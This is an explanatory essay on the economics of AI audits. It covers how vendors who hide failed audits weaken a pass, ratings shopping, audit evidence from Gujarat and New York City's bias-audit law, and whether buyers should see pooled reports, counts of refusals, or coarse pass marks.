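With up to four audits, surplus is the same as when a vendor visits k hospitals in turn, because one pass is again enough for a sale. With five, a hospital that knows k stops buying, because a pass no longer gives it the 60% chance it needs. A hospital that takes the report at face value keeps buying and loses money on average.

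A low-cost hospital suffers less. With two audits its surplus rises from 0.275 to 0.315, and seeing both reports would not raise it further, because the hospital would buy after a split result anyway. Hiding reports starts to hurt it at three audits, when its surplus is 0.311 instead of the 0.323 it would get if it saw every report. At ten audits, its surplus is 0.263 instead of 0.369.

Blackwell's theorem doesn't guarantee that either hospital will be at least as well off when the vendor shows only the more favorable of two reports, because that report isn't more informative, in Blackwell's sense, than a single auditor's report. A pass becomes weaker evidence that the system is good, while the lack of a pass becomes stronger evidence that it is bad.

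A hospital that has seen one report but knows five exist could ask for the other four. A vendor with five passes would show them all, so the hospital could count any missing report as a fail. Economists call this unravelling. Sellers with the best news disclose it first, which makes the other sellers' silence look worse, until they disclose too. *The Market for Information Intermediaries and Its Effects* (Weksler, 2018) traces the result to papers by Grossman, Hart and Milgrom from 1980 and 1981. The result doesn't hold if the hospital doesn't know how many reports exist, and a vendor with four failed audits has no reason to mention them.

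The vendor may also have good reason to order a fifth audit. However many auditors have failed a system, the next one still has at least a 20% chance of passing it, so another audit is worth buying whenever a pass would bring in more than five times the fee. At $200,000 an audit, a vendor who expects a profit of more than $1 million from a pass should keep ordering audits until one passes the system. If there are enough auditors to try, the hospital then learns almost nothing from a pass.

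The vendor can also use a single passing audit to sell to every buyer. If he can install his software everywhere and ten high-cost hospitals all buy based on the best of ten audits, total surplus is −0.678, compared with 1.000 when each hospital runs its own audit.

A pass becomes weaker evidence because the vendor chooses which report to show after seeing the results. If the hospital names one auditor before testing starts and reads only her report, a pass again has a likelihood ratio of 4. This holds even if the vendor pays her, as long as the payment doesn't affect her judgement.

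### Certification shopping

Economists have studied this behaviour mostly in bond markets, where the company or bank that issues a security usually pays for its credit rating. In slides on their theory of ratings inflation, Skreta and Veldkamp quote Tom McGuire, a former chief of the rating agency Moody's, as saying that a bank that dislikes a rating can "tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor".

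*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models an issuer who sees several ratings and discloses only the most favourable before auctioning the asset. Each agency is right on average, but the published ratings are too high, and more competition among agencies makes the bias worse. Suppose each rating is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. The better of two independent ratings is then 5 points too high on average, and the best of three is 7.5 too high.

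A seller benefits from shopping for ratings only if the ratings differ. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s without an obvious upward bias until the 2000s. Agencies mostly agreed about simple bonds, but the newer securities were complex enough for them to disagree. Likewise, if the five auditors in the standard example all reach the same verdict on half of systems, the best of their reports has a likelihood ratio of 2.06 instead of 1.49. Independent mistakes therefore harm a buyer who sees only the best report, even though they help one who sees every report. AI systems are complex products without settled tests, so their auditors probably disagree often.

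The bias would shrink if investors ordered the ratings, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that the market for information could collapse. Thorough audits of AI systems might similarly disappear if each hospital had to pay for its own.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model a market with three problems: agencies may understate risk to win business, issuers buy only the ratings they like, and some investors take ratings at face value. They find that two agencies produce less total surplus than one, for the same rating policy, because the second agency gives the issuer another source of ratings. Agencies are also more likely to understate risk in a boom.

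Their remedy is to make the issuer pay before the agency proposes a rating, so the agency earns nothing extra by pleasing the issuer, and to require by law the publication of every rating the agency produces. With an advance fee alone, the issuer could still withhold a bad rating.

Auditors who compete for vendors' business may prefer to offer secrecy. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models sellers who want a chance at a high rating but fear the stigma of being turned down. It identifies conditions under which a seller applies first to a demanding certifier that doesn't publicise rejections and then, if rejected, to an easier one. Academics do this when they submit a paper to a leading journal and, if it is rejected, to a lesser one. Weksler describes a commercial example in which Standard & Poor's offered corporate governance ratings that companies could keep confidential,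 and promised not to reveal which companies had asked for one.

### An appraiser who closes the market

Secret appraisals can also stop trade altogether. In Weksler's model, a seller has a rough idea of what his asset is worth and can pay an appraiser to find out exactly. Buyers can't see whether he has hired one, and he shows them the appraisal only if it helps him.

A simpler example has the same logic. Suppose a start-up owns the exclusive rights to an AI system that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to it, and it doesn't know the true value. Any buyer would value the system at 0.1 more than the start-up does. Without an appraiser, buyers pay 0.6. The start-up always sells, because the system is worth only 0.5 to it on average.

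Now an appraiser offers to find out the value for 0.2. If buyers still paid 0.6 for a system without a report, the start-up would do better to order an appraisal secretly. Half the time it would show a good report and sell for 1.1, and half the time it would hide a bad one and sell for 0.6, for an average of 0.65 after the fee. But if every start-up did this, only worthless systems would reach buyers without a report, and buyers would pay just 0.1 for them. An appraisal would then bring in 0.4 on average after the fee, less than the 0.5 from keeping the system. Start-ups therefore keep their systems, and the surplus of 0.1 from each sale is lost.

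Start-ups would buy the appraisal and still sell if it cost less than 0.1, and would ignore it if it cost more than 0.25. Weksler likewise finds that a market can collapse when the fee exceeds the gains from trade. Even without a collapse, the appraiser can only reduce efficiency in his main model. But when the seller knows the asset's value perfectly from the start, the appraiser helps by letting the seller prove it.

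Trade in the example would survive if buyers could see that the start-up had ordered an appraisal. They would treat a missing report as a bad one, so the start-up would gain nothing by ordering an appraisal.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

Some of the best evidence on paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year experiment at 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

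About half of the plants, picked at random, kept the old system. For the others, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. At least 52 of every 59 violators must therefore have passed. Even if every compliant plant passed, a pass was at most about 1.13 times as likely for a compliant plant as for a violator, roughly the same ratio as for the best of ten honest audits in the standard example.

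Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. Those who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better people. In response, the plants cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the fixed fee or the checks. Applying the same design to AI would also be hard, because nobody can check whether a triage system is worth deploying as quickly as an engineer can return to a chimney and measure again.

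Evidence from bonds is less clear. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the period when a third agency, Fitch, won business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch had a larger market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were worse at predicting defaults. This fits the theory that an additional certifier weakens the others. But Fitch didn't enter industries at random. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found that the link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings disappeared once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries.

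### Paying auditors whose quality nobody can see

In Gujarat, the experimenters could reward accuracy because they could measure it. In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) ask how a government should pay AI auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad. Their model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and every company must use an auditor. An auditor can invest in good testing tools, at a net loss of 1, or do without them and catch no unsafe companies. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding how safely to work, and higher-earning strategies spread through the population.

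A flat subsidy doesn't help, because both kinds of auditor collect it. Paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch also fails, because companies that know an auditor is good behave safely and leave her nobody to catch. Suppose the reward is 4 and a good auditor catches half of unsafe companies. She expects to earn 2 from an unsafe company, which covers her loss of 1, but she earns no reward from safe companies and so loses money. Bova and colleagues call such rewards "Adversarial Incentives".

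They recommend paying auditors every time unless the government finds that an auditor missed unsafe behaviour she should have caught. A good auditor is then paid for deterring bad conduct, and a poor one risks losing her fee. The scheme works only if the government keeps enough expertise of its own to discover what auditors missed. It can also slow companies down when the risks are low.

In this model, companies choose how safe to make their systems, whereas in the standard example quality is fixed before the audit. If audits lead vendors to build better systems, Akkar's measure of surplus leaves out that benefit.

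### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, lets employers choose their own auditors. Those that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and must publish a summary. Langenbucher (2026) explains in *AI Gatekeepers* that the auditor must not have helped develop the tool or hold a financial stake in the employer or the vendor.

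The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US agencies generally see a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and Groves (2024) notes in *Code & conduct* that the law doesn't require employers to stop using a biased tool.

Few audits have appeared. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. An earlier study they cite found 13 reports, in which 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

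Those high ratios could mean that most hiring tools are fair, or that employers with worse results don't publish them. The second explanation is possible because the law lets each employer decide whether its tool falls within the legal definition. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing report means the law doesn't apply, the employer ignored it, or an audit went badly. Some employers and auditors also replaced each old report with the new one, which erased the record of earlier results.

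A published pass can also mislead. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 once they allowed for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of tools that pass bias audits yet discriminate by race and role. Combining results across jobs can hide discrimination. If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women for one job, and the reverse for another with the same number of applicants, the combined ratio is 1, although the ratio within each job is 0.6.

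Enforcement was weak at first. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the agency.

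Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of the potential violations concerned the auditors' independence. Their firm sells bias audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. They also report that the agency saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

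The agency has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more money and staff, and lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that has used the definition to avoid complying now takes a larger risk.

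Despite its faults, the law gave auditors a standard test. Auditors also told Groves that it had led some companies to adopt wider safeguards they might not otherwise have introduced.

### Who chooses the auditor under other rules

Most other rules also let the company under audit choose. Under the EU's AI Act, as Langenbucher explains, providers of most high-risk systems can assess themselves or hire a notified body, an organisation that a public authority has approved to certify products. A provider that wants a certificate can generally pick any notified body in its country. The organisation that deploys the system never deals with the notified body.

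There are exceptions. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body if the provider hasn't fully applied official technical standards. When police, immigration or asylum authorities put certain biometric systems into service, a public supervisor assesses them, so the provider can't choose its assessor. Medical devices and other products that already needed outside certification keep their existing certifiers, who also check compliance with the AI Act. The duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

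The AI Act has a safeguard against shopping around for a certifier. A provider applying to a notified body must declare that it hasn't submitted the same application to another one, and a notified body that refuses a certificate must inform the others. The next certifier therefore learns of a refusal, unlike the next hospital in Akkar's market. But a provider that can assess itself may avoid certifiers.

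Rules for the most advanced models cover disclosure more than the choice of auditor. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, commits developers of the riskiest models to independent outside evaluation. It lets them choose the evaluator and makes exceptions, including one for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

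The EU's Digital Services Act goes further on payment. Very large online platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the same auditor can't serve for more than ten years in a row. The fee rule removes the reward for a favourable finding within one contract, though an auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year.

### Do reputation and liability keep auditors honest?

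The usual reply is that an auditor who passes a bad system to please one vendor would put all her other business at risk. She works for many clients, and her signature is worth paying for only while buyers trust it. Langenbucher calls this trust reputational capital and notes that scholars broadly agree it matters.

Buyers can weed out lax auditors only if they find out when an auditor was wrong. Suppose a pass from a lax auditor is as weak a signal as the best of five honest reports, so that 40% of the systems she passes are bad, compared with 20% for an honest auditor. If buyers drop any auditor when at least four of her first ten passed systems turn out badly, they would drop 62% of lax auditors but also 12% of honest ones. They would also need public results from all ten deployments, and hospitals that keep their audits private are unlikely to publish their failures.

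Langenbucher identifies other weak points. An auditor may care more about one large client than about her wider reputation, especially if that client also buys consulting services. New firms that specialise in AI have little reputation to lose and may attract business by being lenient. Established accounting firms have more to lose, but they also have more consulting clients to please. Repeat business can therefore make auditors stricter or more lenient, depending on whether the repeat customer is the buyer or the vendor.

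Professional qualifications could help buyers judge new firms. But Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warn in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that the bodies that train and certify AI auditors may compete by making their courses cheaper and faster, and call for governments to set minimum requirements.

Auditors' liability is also uncertain. Langenbucher describes the case of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality procedures, and injured patients sued TÜV. In 2017, the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine the implants, and left compensation to national law. German judges then found that TÜV had done its job, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. The EU now requires surprise inspections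 of medical device makers.

Some scholars would make certifiers pay for any harm caused by what they approve, even if they were careful. Langenbucher thinks this would work badly for AI auditors, because terms such as "fairness" have no settled meaning and auditors would protect themselves by demanding excessive precautions. She prefers official accreditation, rules on independence, and publication of auditors' methods.

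All these pressures act on the auditor and may well make each report more honest. But in the standard example, where a vendor commissions five audits and shows only the one pass, every auditor is already honest, and the four who failed his system have reputations as good as the fifth's. A hospital could instead make the vendor liable by having him warrant in the contract that no other auditor has tested the same version of the system. He would then risk a lawsuit if a hidden report came to light, for instance when one of the other auditors had to produce her files in court.

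## What should buyers be told: every report, the number of refusals, or only pass or fail?

When a vendor hides failed audits or hospitals keep them private, the next buyer decides without that evidence. A regulator or a group of hospitals could reveal some of it by announcing that a hospital has refused a system or by publishing the audit reports themselves. A regulator could instead limit how much detail each auditor gives her own client.

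### Private reports, visible refusals and pooled reports

Suppose a vendor has one installation to sell, and each hospital has one auditor from the standard example. With private reports, a hospital sees only its own auditor's findings. With visible refusals, it also knows how many hospitals have turned the system down, but not what their auditors found. With pooled reports, all the auditors test the system before anyone buys it, and every hospital can read every report.

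| Total surplus | Private reports | Visible refusals | Pooled reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost, 3 hospitals | 0.311 | 0.315 | 0.323 |
| Low cost, 5 hospitals | 0.291 | 0.315 | 0.346 |
| Low cost, 10 hospitals | 0.263 | 0.315 | 0.369 |
| High cost, 3 hospitals | 0.052 | 0.100 | 0.148 |
| High cost, 5 hospitals | 0 | 0.100 | 0.171 |
| High cost, 10 hospitals | 0 | 0.100 | 0.192 |

Private reports do worst in every row of the table. Once there are three hospitals, adding more lowers surplus or leaves it at zero if reports are private, doesn't change it if refusals are visible, and raises it if hospitals pool their reports. Hospitals that pool are in the same position as a single buyer with several auditors, and that buyer can't be made worse off by adding another auditor.

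Much of the gain from pooling depends on hospitals waiting for all the reports before they buy. Suppose instead that each hospital can read the reports of hospitals the vendor visited earlier, but doesn't wait for later ones. In the high-cost case, the first hospital then buys any system that passes its own audit, including one in five of the bad systems. Surplus is 0.116 with three hospitals and 0.121 with five, much closer to the figure for visible refusals than to that for full pooling. An archive of old reports is therefore less valuable than an agreement that all hospitals test before any of them buys.

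Making refusals visible can also do harm. If deployment costs 0.17, a hospital that knows it is the vendor's first stop buys the system even if it fails the audit, because the system still has a 20% chance of being good. Total surplus is then 0.330, however many hospitals there are. With private reports, three hospitals can reach 0.370, because each suspects that others have already refused the system and so refuses it after a failed audit. The first hospital loses that suspicion when it can see that nobody has refused.

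### Why later hospitals ignore their own audits

When hospitals can see how many others have refused a system, surplus stops declining because no hospital buys after one or two refusals. In the high-cost case, a system that Eastside has refused has only a 50% chance of being good even if Westside's auditor passes it, so Westside refuses it whatever the auditor finds. In the low-cost case, Westside buys the system if its auditor passes it. If Westside refuses too, the chance is only 20% even after a pass from a third auditor, so no later hospital buys.

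Economists call this an information cascade. Once a hospital would refuse regardless of its own audit, others can't learn from its refusal what that audit found. The fourth hospital knows no more than the third did, so it refuses too, and so does every hospital after it. Ten auditors in a row could pass the system without changing anyone's decision, because each hospital sees only one of those passes.

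Cascades stop most bad systems, but they shut out some good ones too. In the high-cost case, 20% of good systems fail their first audit and never find a buyer. With three private reports, fewer than 1% of good systems go undeployed, and with three pooled reports about 10% do. Visible refusals still produce a higher total surplus than private reports, because they cut the share of bad systems deployed from 49% to 20%. The vendor of a good system that failed once would reasonably see its exclusion as unfair.

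*Counterbalancing Learning and Strategic Incentives in Allocation Markets* (Kang, Koren and colleagues, 2021) shows the same result in a model of donated organs. Each patient in a queue has a private opinion of an organ and can see that everyone ahead of them has declined it. If the first two patients decline the organ, nobody accepts it, however long the queue.

Kang and colleagues propose offering the organ to an odd-numbered group and letting its members vote. If a majority want it, a lottery among those who voted yes decides who gets it. If not, the organ is offered to a larger group, because the failed vote is evidence against the organ and the next group needs stronger evidence to outweigh it. They prove that some scheme of this kind leads to more correct decisions than one-by-one offers whenever a private opinion is more informative than the prior.

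In the standard example, a vote among high-cost hospitals would produce the same surplus as pooled reports, 0.148 with three hospitals and 0.171 with five, without anyone reading another hospital's audit. A vote among seven would not work, because a hospital whose auditor had failed the system would vote yes anyway. It could receive the system only if at least three others wanted it, and that would be good evidence that its own auditor was wrong. The same problem arises with only three low-cost hospitals, since they need less evidence to buy.

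### When the vendor can name his price

The table assumes a fixed price, so a refusal always means the hospital found too little evidence to buy at that price. Because real vendors negotiate, a hospital might refuse either because the audit was bad or because the vendor asked for too much, and a public count of refusals doesn't distinguish the two.

Suppose the auditor again has two kinds of pass: "excellent", which 20% of good systems and no bad ones get, and "satisfactory". If the vendor asks a price that only an excellent rating would justify, a refusal lowers the chance that the system is good from 50% to 44%. If he asks a price that a satisfactory rating would also justify, a refusal lowers it to 20%. A vendor who was refused at the high price would therefore like the next hospital to know what he asked. If the record shows only the refusal, he can't prove what he asked, so he has less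 reason to ask the high price.

*Sequential Credit Markets* (Axelson and Makarov, 2017) works out this argument for an entrepreneur who visits investors one at a time and proposes the interest rate. A credit registry that shows how often he has applied, but not on what terms, leads him to offer investors more than he otherwise would. Refusal of a higher offer is worse news about him, and he may be unable to borrow after only a few refusals. Investors also keep some of the gains from trade, no matter how many compete.

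Without a registry, an entrepreneur on his first visit can signal that he is new by asking for a low rate. Investors believe him because someone with few investors left to try wouldn't risk being refused. In the draft, this signalling removes investors' profits as the number of investors grows.

In the published version, *Sequential credit markets* (2026), Axelson and Makarov still find that investors profit despite competition, but the main inefficiency in the abstract is now overinvestment, with too many bad projects getting funded. Those profits attract too many investors and leave too few entrepreneurs willing to enter. Less transparency restores competition but may lower efficiency, so the results don't clearly favor secrecy.

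*Leveraging to Lend* (Axelson and Makarov, 2026) attributes the overinvestment to private funding terms. Investors can see how long an entrepreneur has been looking for money, but not the terms he agreed with earlier investors. If he and an investor agree on a lax standard for funding, later investors don't find out, so their opinion of him doesn't change. The two therefore ignore the damage a lax standard does to the meaning of a refusal. When investors can use only their own money, those he visits early get a disproportionate share of the profits. In the paper's main model, where investors can also raise money from outsiders, the assumptions about signals let him visit every investor, so visible refusals don't always cause an early breakdown.

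These results differ from the table's because the vendor in the table has no terms to choose, so buyers who see a refusal also know what the hospital refused, and because the audits have only two outcomes. In *Transparency in Sequential Common-Value Trade*, Preusser and Speit (2023) find that a seller who sets the terms does worst when buyers can see his time on the market but not his earlier terms, provided buyers' signals are finely graded. With only two possible signals, buyers earn nothing whether the market is open, secret or in between. Every sale is worthwhile in their model, so transparency affects only how the gains are divided.

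The 2017 draft's results on total surplus partly match the table. If investors never dislike a good project, as in the auction example, a single visible refusal proves that a project is bad and ends the search. Surplus is then as high as with one investor, and the entrepreneur receives all of it. When many investors bid at once, surplus falls towards half that level. Ending the search early therefore helps when bad projects would otherwise get too many chances.

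The draft's remedy is for the registry to record the terms as well as the refusals, in which case the entrepreneur would always prefer it to having no registry. For AI systems, this would mean recording the price each hospital turned down, which vendors and hospitals may both want to keep confidential.

### Refused lungs and unsold houses

Some of the best evidence on how people respond to earlier refusals comes from transplant medicine. In the United States, a donor's lungs are offered to one patient at a time in order of priority, and each patient learns their place in the order and why any earlier patients refused. A patient who is offered the lungs in tenth place therefore knows that the nine ahead turned them down.

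Doval, Echenique and colleagues (2024), in *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision*, studied 548 donors whose lungs a large US organ agency offered in 2019 and 2020. Patients who were first in line accepted about 21% of offers, and those second in line accepted 11%. For 47% of donors, every patient offered the lungs refused them, although the agency offers only lungs it considers usable.

Patients with high priority also tend to be sicker and closer to the donor, which could explain part of the drop. After controlling for these and other differences, each further place down the list still lowered the odds of acceptance by about 5%. Patients also give a quick provisional answer before the final one, and their place had no clear effect on it. The provisional answer seems to depend mostly on whether the patient and the surgeons are available, so this result supports the idea that place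 matters as evidence of quality.

Doval and colleagues then simulated other rules. Hiding patients' places in line led to the most transplants, but each transplant brought the least benefit on average and lungs took the longest to place. Showing patients all the private assessments made by those ahead of them brought the most benefit per transplant and placed lungs fastest. The advantage of sharing full assessments is consistent with the table. But the simulated patients who didn't know their place relied only on their own assessment, whereas Akkar's buyers allow for the possibility of earlier refusals. Benefit per transplant also differs from total surplus because it leaves out patients who didn't get one.

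Earlier studies of kidneys differ on how much waste such inferences cause. According to Doval and colleagues, a 2010 study found that removing these inferences would save organs, while a 2020 study found no significant improvement in the rate of organ waste.

The order of offers also affects what a refusal means. When the simulation offered lungs first to the patients most likely to accept, 46.3% of donors' lungs went to a recipient, compared with 49.3% in the reverse order. A refusal by someone who badly wanted the organ is a stronger sign that it is poor. But offering lungs to these patients first also brought more benefit per transplant, and lungs went to about the fifth patient in line instead of the fifteenth. Likewise, a hospital has more reason to worry when a triage system is refused by another hospital that urgently needed it than by one with little use for it.

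Recording the reasons for refusals, as the lung system does, could help buyers of AI too. Suppose half of high-cost hospitals have no budget, and five hospitals can see one another's refusals but not the reasons. Hospitals stop considering the AI system after three refusals, even if all three were for lack of budget, and surplus is 0.076. If the record shows which hospitals had no budget, others can disregard those refusals, and surplus rises to 0.097. Hospitals would have to give honest reasons, though, and some might say "no budget" just to turn down a vendor politely.

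Home sellers in Massachusetts could once reset a home's "days on market" by listing it again. Tucker, Zhang and Zhu (2013) found that after the property listing service stopped this, the affected homes sold for less. That fits the idea that buyers treat a long listing as bad news, but a lower price doesn't show whether total surplus rose. An AI vendor could similarly hide a refusal by giving the refused system a new version number.

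### The case for telling each hospital less

If hospitals won't share their reports, giving each one less detail can raise total surplus. Suppose two low-cost hospitals have two auditors each. With full private reports, each hospital buys a system that passes at least one audit, and surplus is 0.301. If the auditors instead tell their hospital only whether both of them passed the system, and each hospital buys only when both did, surplus is 0.317.

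The mark works by hiding whether a system without it passed one audit or none. A hospital that saw a split result would estimate a 39% chance that the system is good and buy it. A hospital that sees only that the mark is missing must allow for both auditors having failed the system, so it estimates a 21% chance and refuses. This keeps bad systems from being sold on their third or fourth audit.

The gain is larger in bigger markets. With five low-cost hospitals, surplus is 0.263 if each reads both of its own reports in full and 0.350 if each sees only the mark. Pooling all ten reports would yield 0.369, so the mark provides most of the benefit of pooling without hospitals sharing their findings.

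The mark also makes a worse outcome possible. If every hospital buys whatever it sees, being offered a system doesn't suggest that others refused it. An unmarked system then has a 27% chance of being good, so buying it is sensible at a cost of 0.25, and surplus stays at 0.250. Full reports rule this out because a hospital that sees two fails knows the system has at most a 6% chance of being good and refuses it. Akkar warns that coarser information can create such new equilibria, and his results on the best report assume that buyers reach the most selective equilibrium. A regulator who introduced the mark would have to persuade hospitals to treat a missing mark as a bad sign.

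In Akkar's model, a regulator can limit what auditors report to buyers but can't make buyers share it. Akkar shows that the regulator needs only two messages, "buy" and "refuse", since those are the buyer's only choices. The regulator should recommend buying only when the findings would justify it even if every other buyer had been told to refuse. Within that limit, the standard should be as lenient as possible.

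This rule is always best when the deployment cost is at least as high as the prior, as in the high-cost case. When the average system is worth deploying, the regulator must also check that buyers would follow her recommendations, and may need to move the threshold if they would not.

For the two low-cost hospitals with two auditors each, the rule would give the mark to every system with two passes and to about 19% of those with a split result, chosen at random. The extra marks would raise surplus by less than 0.001, so giving the mark only for two passes is good enough. Random selection matters more when each hospital has only one auditor. With five high-cost hospitals, the best rule would withhold about two-thirds of passes at random and raise surplus from zero to 0.070. An auditor would probably struggle to justify that to her client, and letting buyers see refusals would raise surplus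 more, to 0.100.

Bank supervision already has a less extreme version of this idea. European Central Bank guidelines from 2024, which Akkar quotes, tell banks to be "more restrictive with positive overrides than with negative ones". This means it should be harder for a loan officer to approve an applicant the scoring model rejected than to reject one it accepted. Supervisors mostly justify such limits by doubting banks' ability to judge borrowers. Akkar's argument supports the same policy even when every loan officer judges well, because the applicants they approve against the model may already have applied to other banks.

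### What an AI audit report might contain

Proposals for AI audit reports also combine disclosure with simple verdicts. Langenbucher suggests that auditors publish general information about their testing methods and standards, and that each system receive a compact certificate or score. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a standard report that states the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

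Akkar's argument for coarse reports barely supports a coarse public certificate. His regulator hides detail because each buyer sees different evidence and can't tell what the others saw. When everyone can read the same report, that problem disappears, and extra detail can only help. If the two low-cost hospitals with two auditors each pooled all four reports in full, surplus would be 0.342, compared with 0.317 if each published only whether its system had the double-pass mark.

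A single public mark also can't suit buyers with different costs. Suppose two auditors test a system that the vendor can install everywhere, and hospitals see only whether both passed it. A high-cost hospital loses nothing, since it would buy only after two passes, and its surplus is 0.116. A low-cost hospital would buy even a system without the mark, so the audits add nothing to its surplus of 0.250. If it saw both results, it would refuse only systems with two fails, and its surplus would be 0.315.

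Lowering the standard to one pass helps the low-cost hospital but reduces the high-cost hospital's surplus to 0.084. A score of zero, one or two passes serves both hospitals, which is a good reason to prefer scores to certificates. Langenbucher's proposal allows for both scores and certificates.

A hospital can't interpret a score without the published information about methods. It needs to know roughly how often the auditor passes good and bad systems, and whether two auditors relied on the same test. The level of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* would help with the first, because a pass should count for less if the auditor took the company's word for most things than if the auditor checked them.

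*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for instance after a major change to the model. This protects hospitals from relying on a pass given to an earlier version of the system. But if bad findings lapse too, a vendor can clear its record with a minor update. Old failures could stay on record alongside a list of what the vendor had changed, so that a hospital could judge whether the changes addressed them.

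Both proposals mainly concern what auditors disclose, so hospitals' refusals would need a separate record. Going by the table, that record would add little where full reports were already public, but would be more useful where reports had to stay private.

### What publication costs

A published audit report that explains how to get past a system's safeguards helps attackers as well as buyers, and one that describes a company's training methods helps its competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that many such details should stay confidential, and adds that outsiders would often need an expert to interpret them. It also calls for protecting audit criteria against gaming, since a developer who knows the test cases can prepare for them.

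These objections apply more to the evidence behind a verdict than to the verdict itself. To pool reports in the standard example, a hospital needs only each auditor's result and its likelihood ratio, not the test cases or the model's inner workings. Real hospitals need somewhat more, because a system may suit one hospital's patients and not another's. But results by age group or type of illness reveal few trade secrets. Even publishing methods in general terms, as Langenbucher proposes, could make some tests easier to game.

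Pooling also requires more testing. Suppose three hospitals pay 0.02 for each audit, and those that pool stop once two auditors agree.

| Three hospitals, after audit fees | Audits per system, low cost | Surplus, low cost | Audits per system, high cost | Surplus, high cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reports | 1.84 | 0.274 | 1.84 | 0.015 |
| Visible refusals | 1.5 | 0.285 | 1 | 0.080 |
| Pooled reports | 2.32 | 0.277 | 2.32 | 0.102 |

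Pooled reports are still best in the high-cost case, but visible refusals are now slightly better in the low-cost case because hospitals save money by not commissioning audits that couldn't change their decision. A list of refusals may be the better choice where testing is expensive and mistakes cost fairly little.

The hardest problem may be getting anyone to pay for a report. Suppose ten high-cost hospitals are considering a system that the vendor can install in all of them. They would all use the same auditor, so one report is enough, and it is worth 0.100 to each hospital. If reports are private, each hospital pays the fee of 0.02 and gains 0.080 net, for a total gain of 0.80. If one hospital pays and publishes the report, the total gain is 0.98.

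But each hospital would rather another hospital paid. If they decide separately and all follow the same strategy, each commissions the audit with a probability of about 16%, and there is a one-in-six chance that nobody does. Each hospital's expected gain is again 0.080, so on average they gain nothing from publication. To benefit, they would need to agree to share the fee, with each paying only 0.002.

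A large buyer could also pay for an audit and publish the result, or require an audit before it buys. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits for their own purchases, especially in areas such as health and defence. If government contracts also required a published summary, smaller buyers would get evidence they could not afford to produce themselves.
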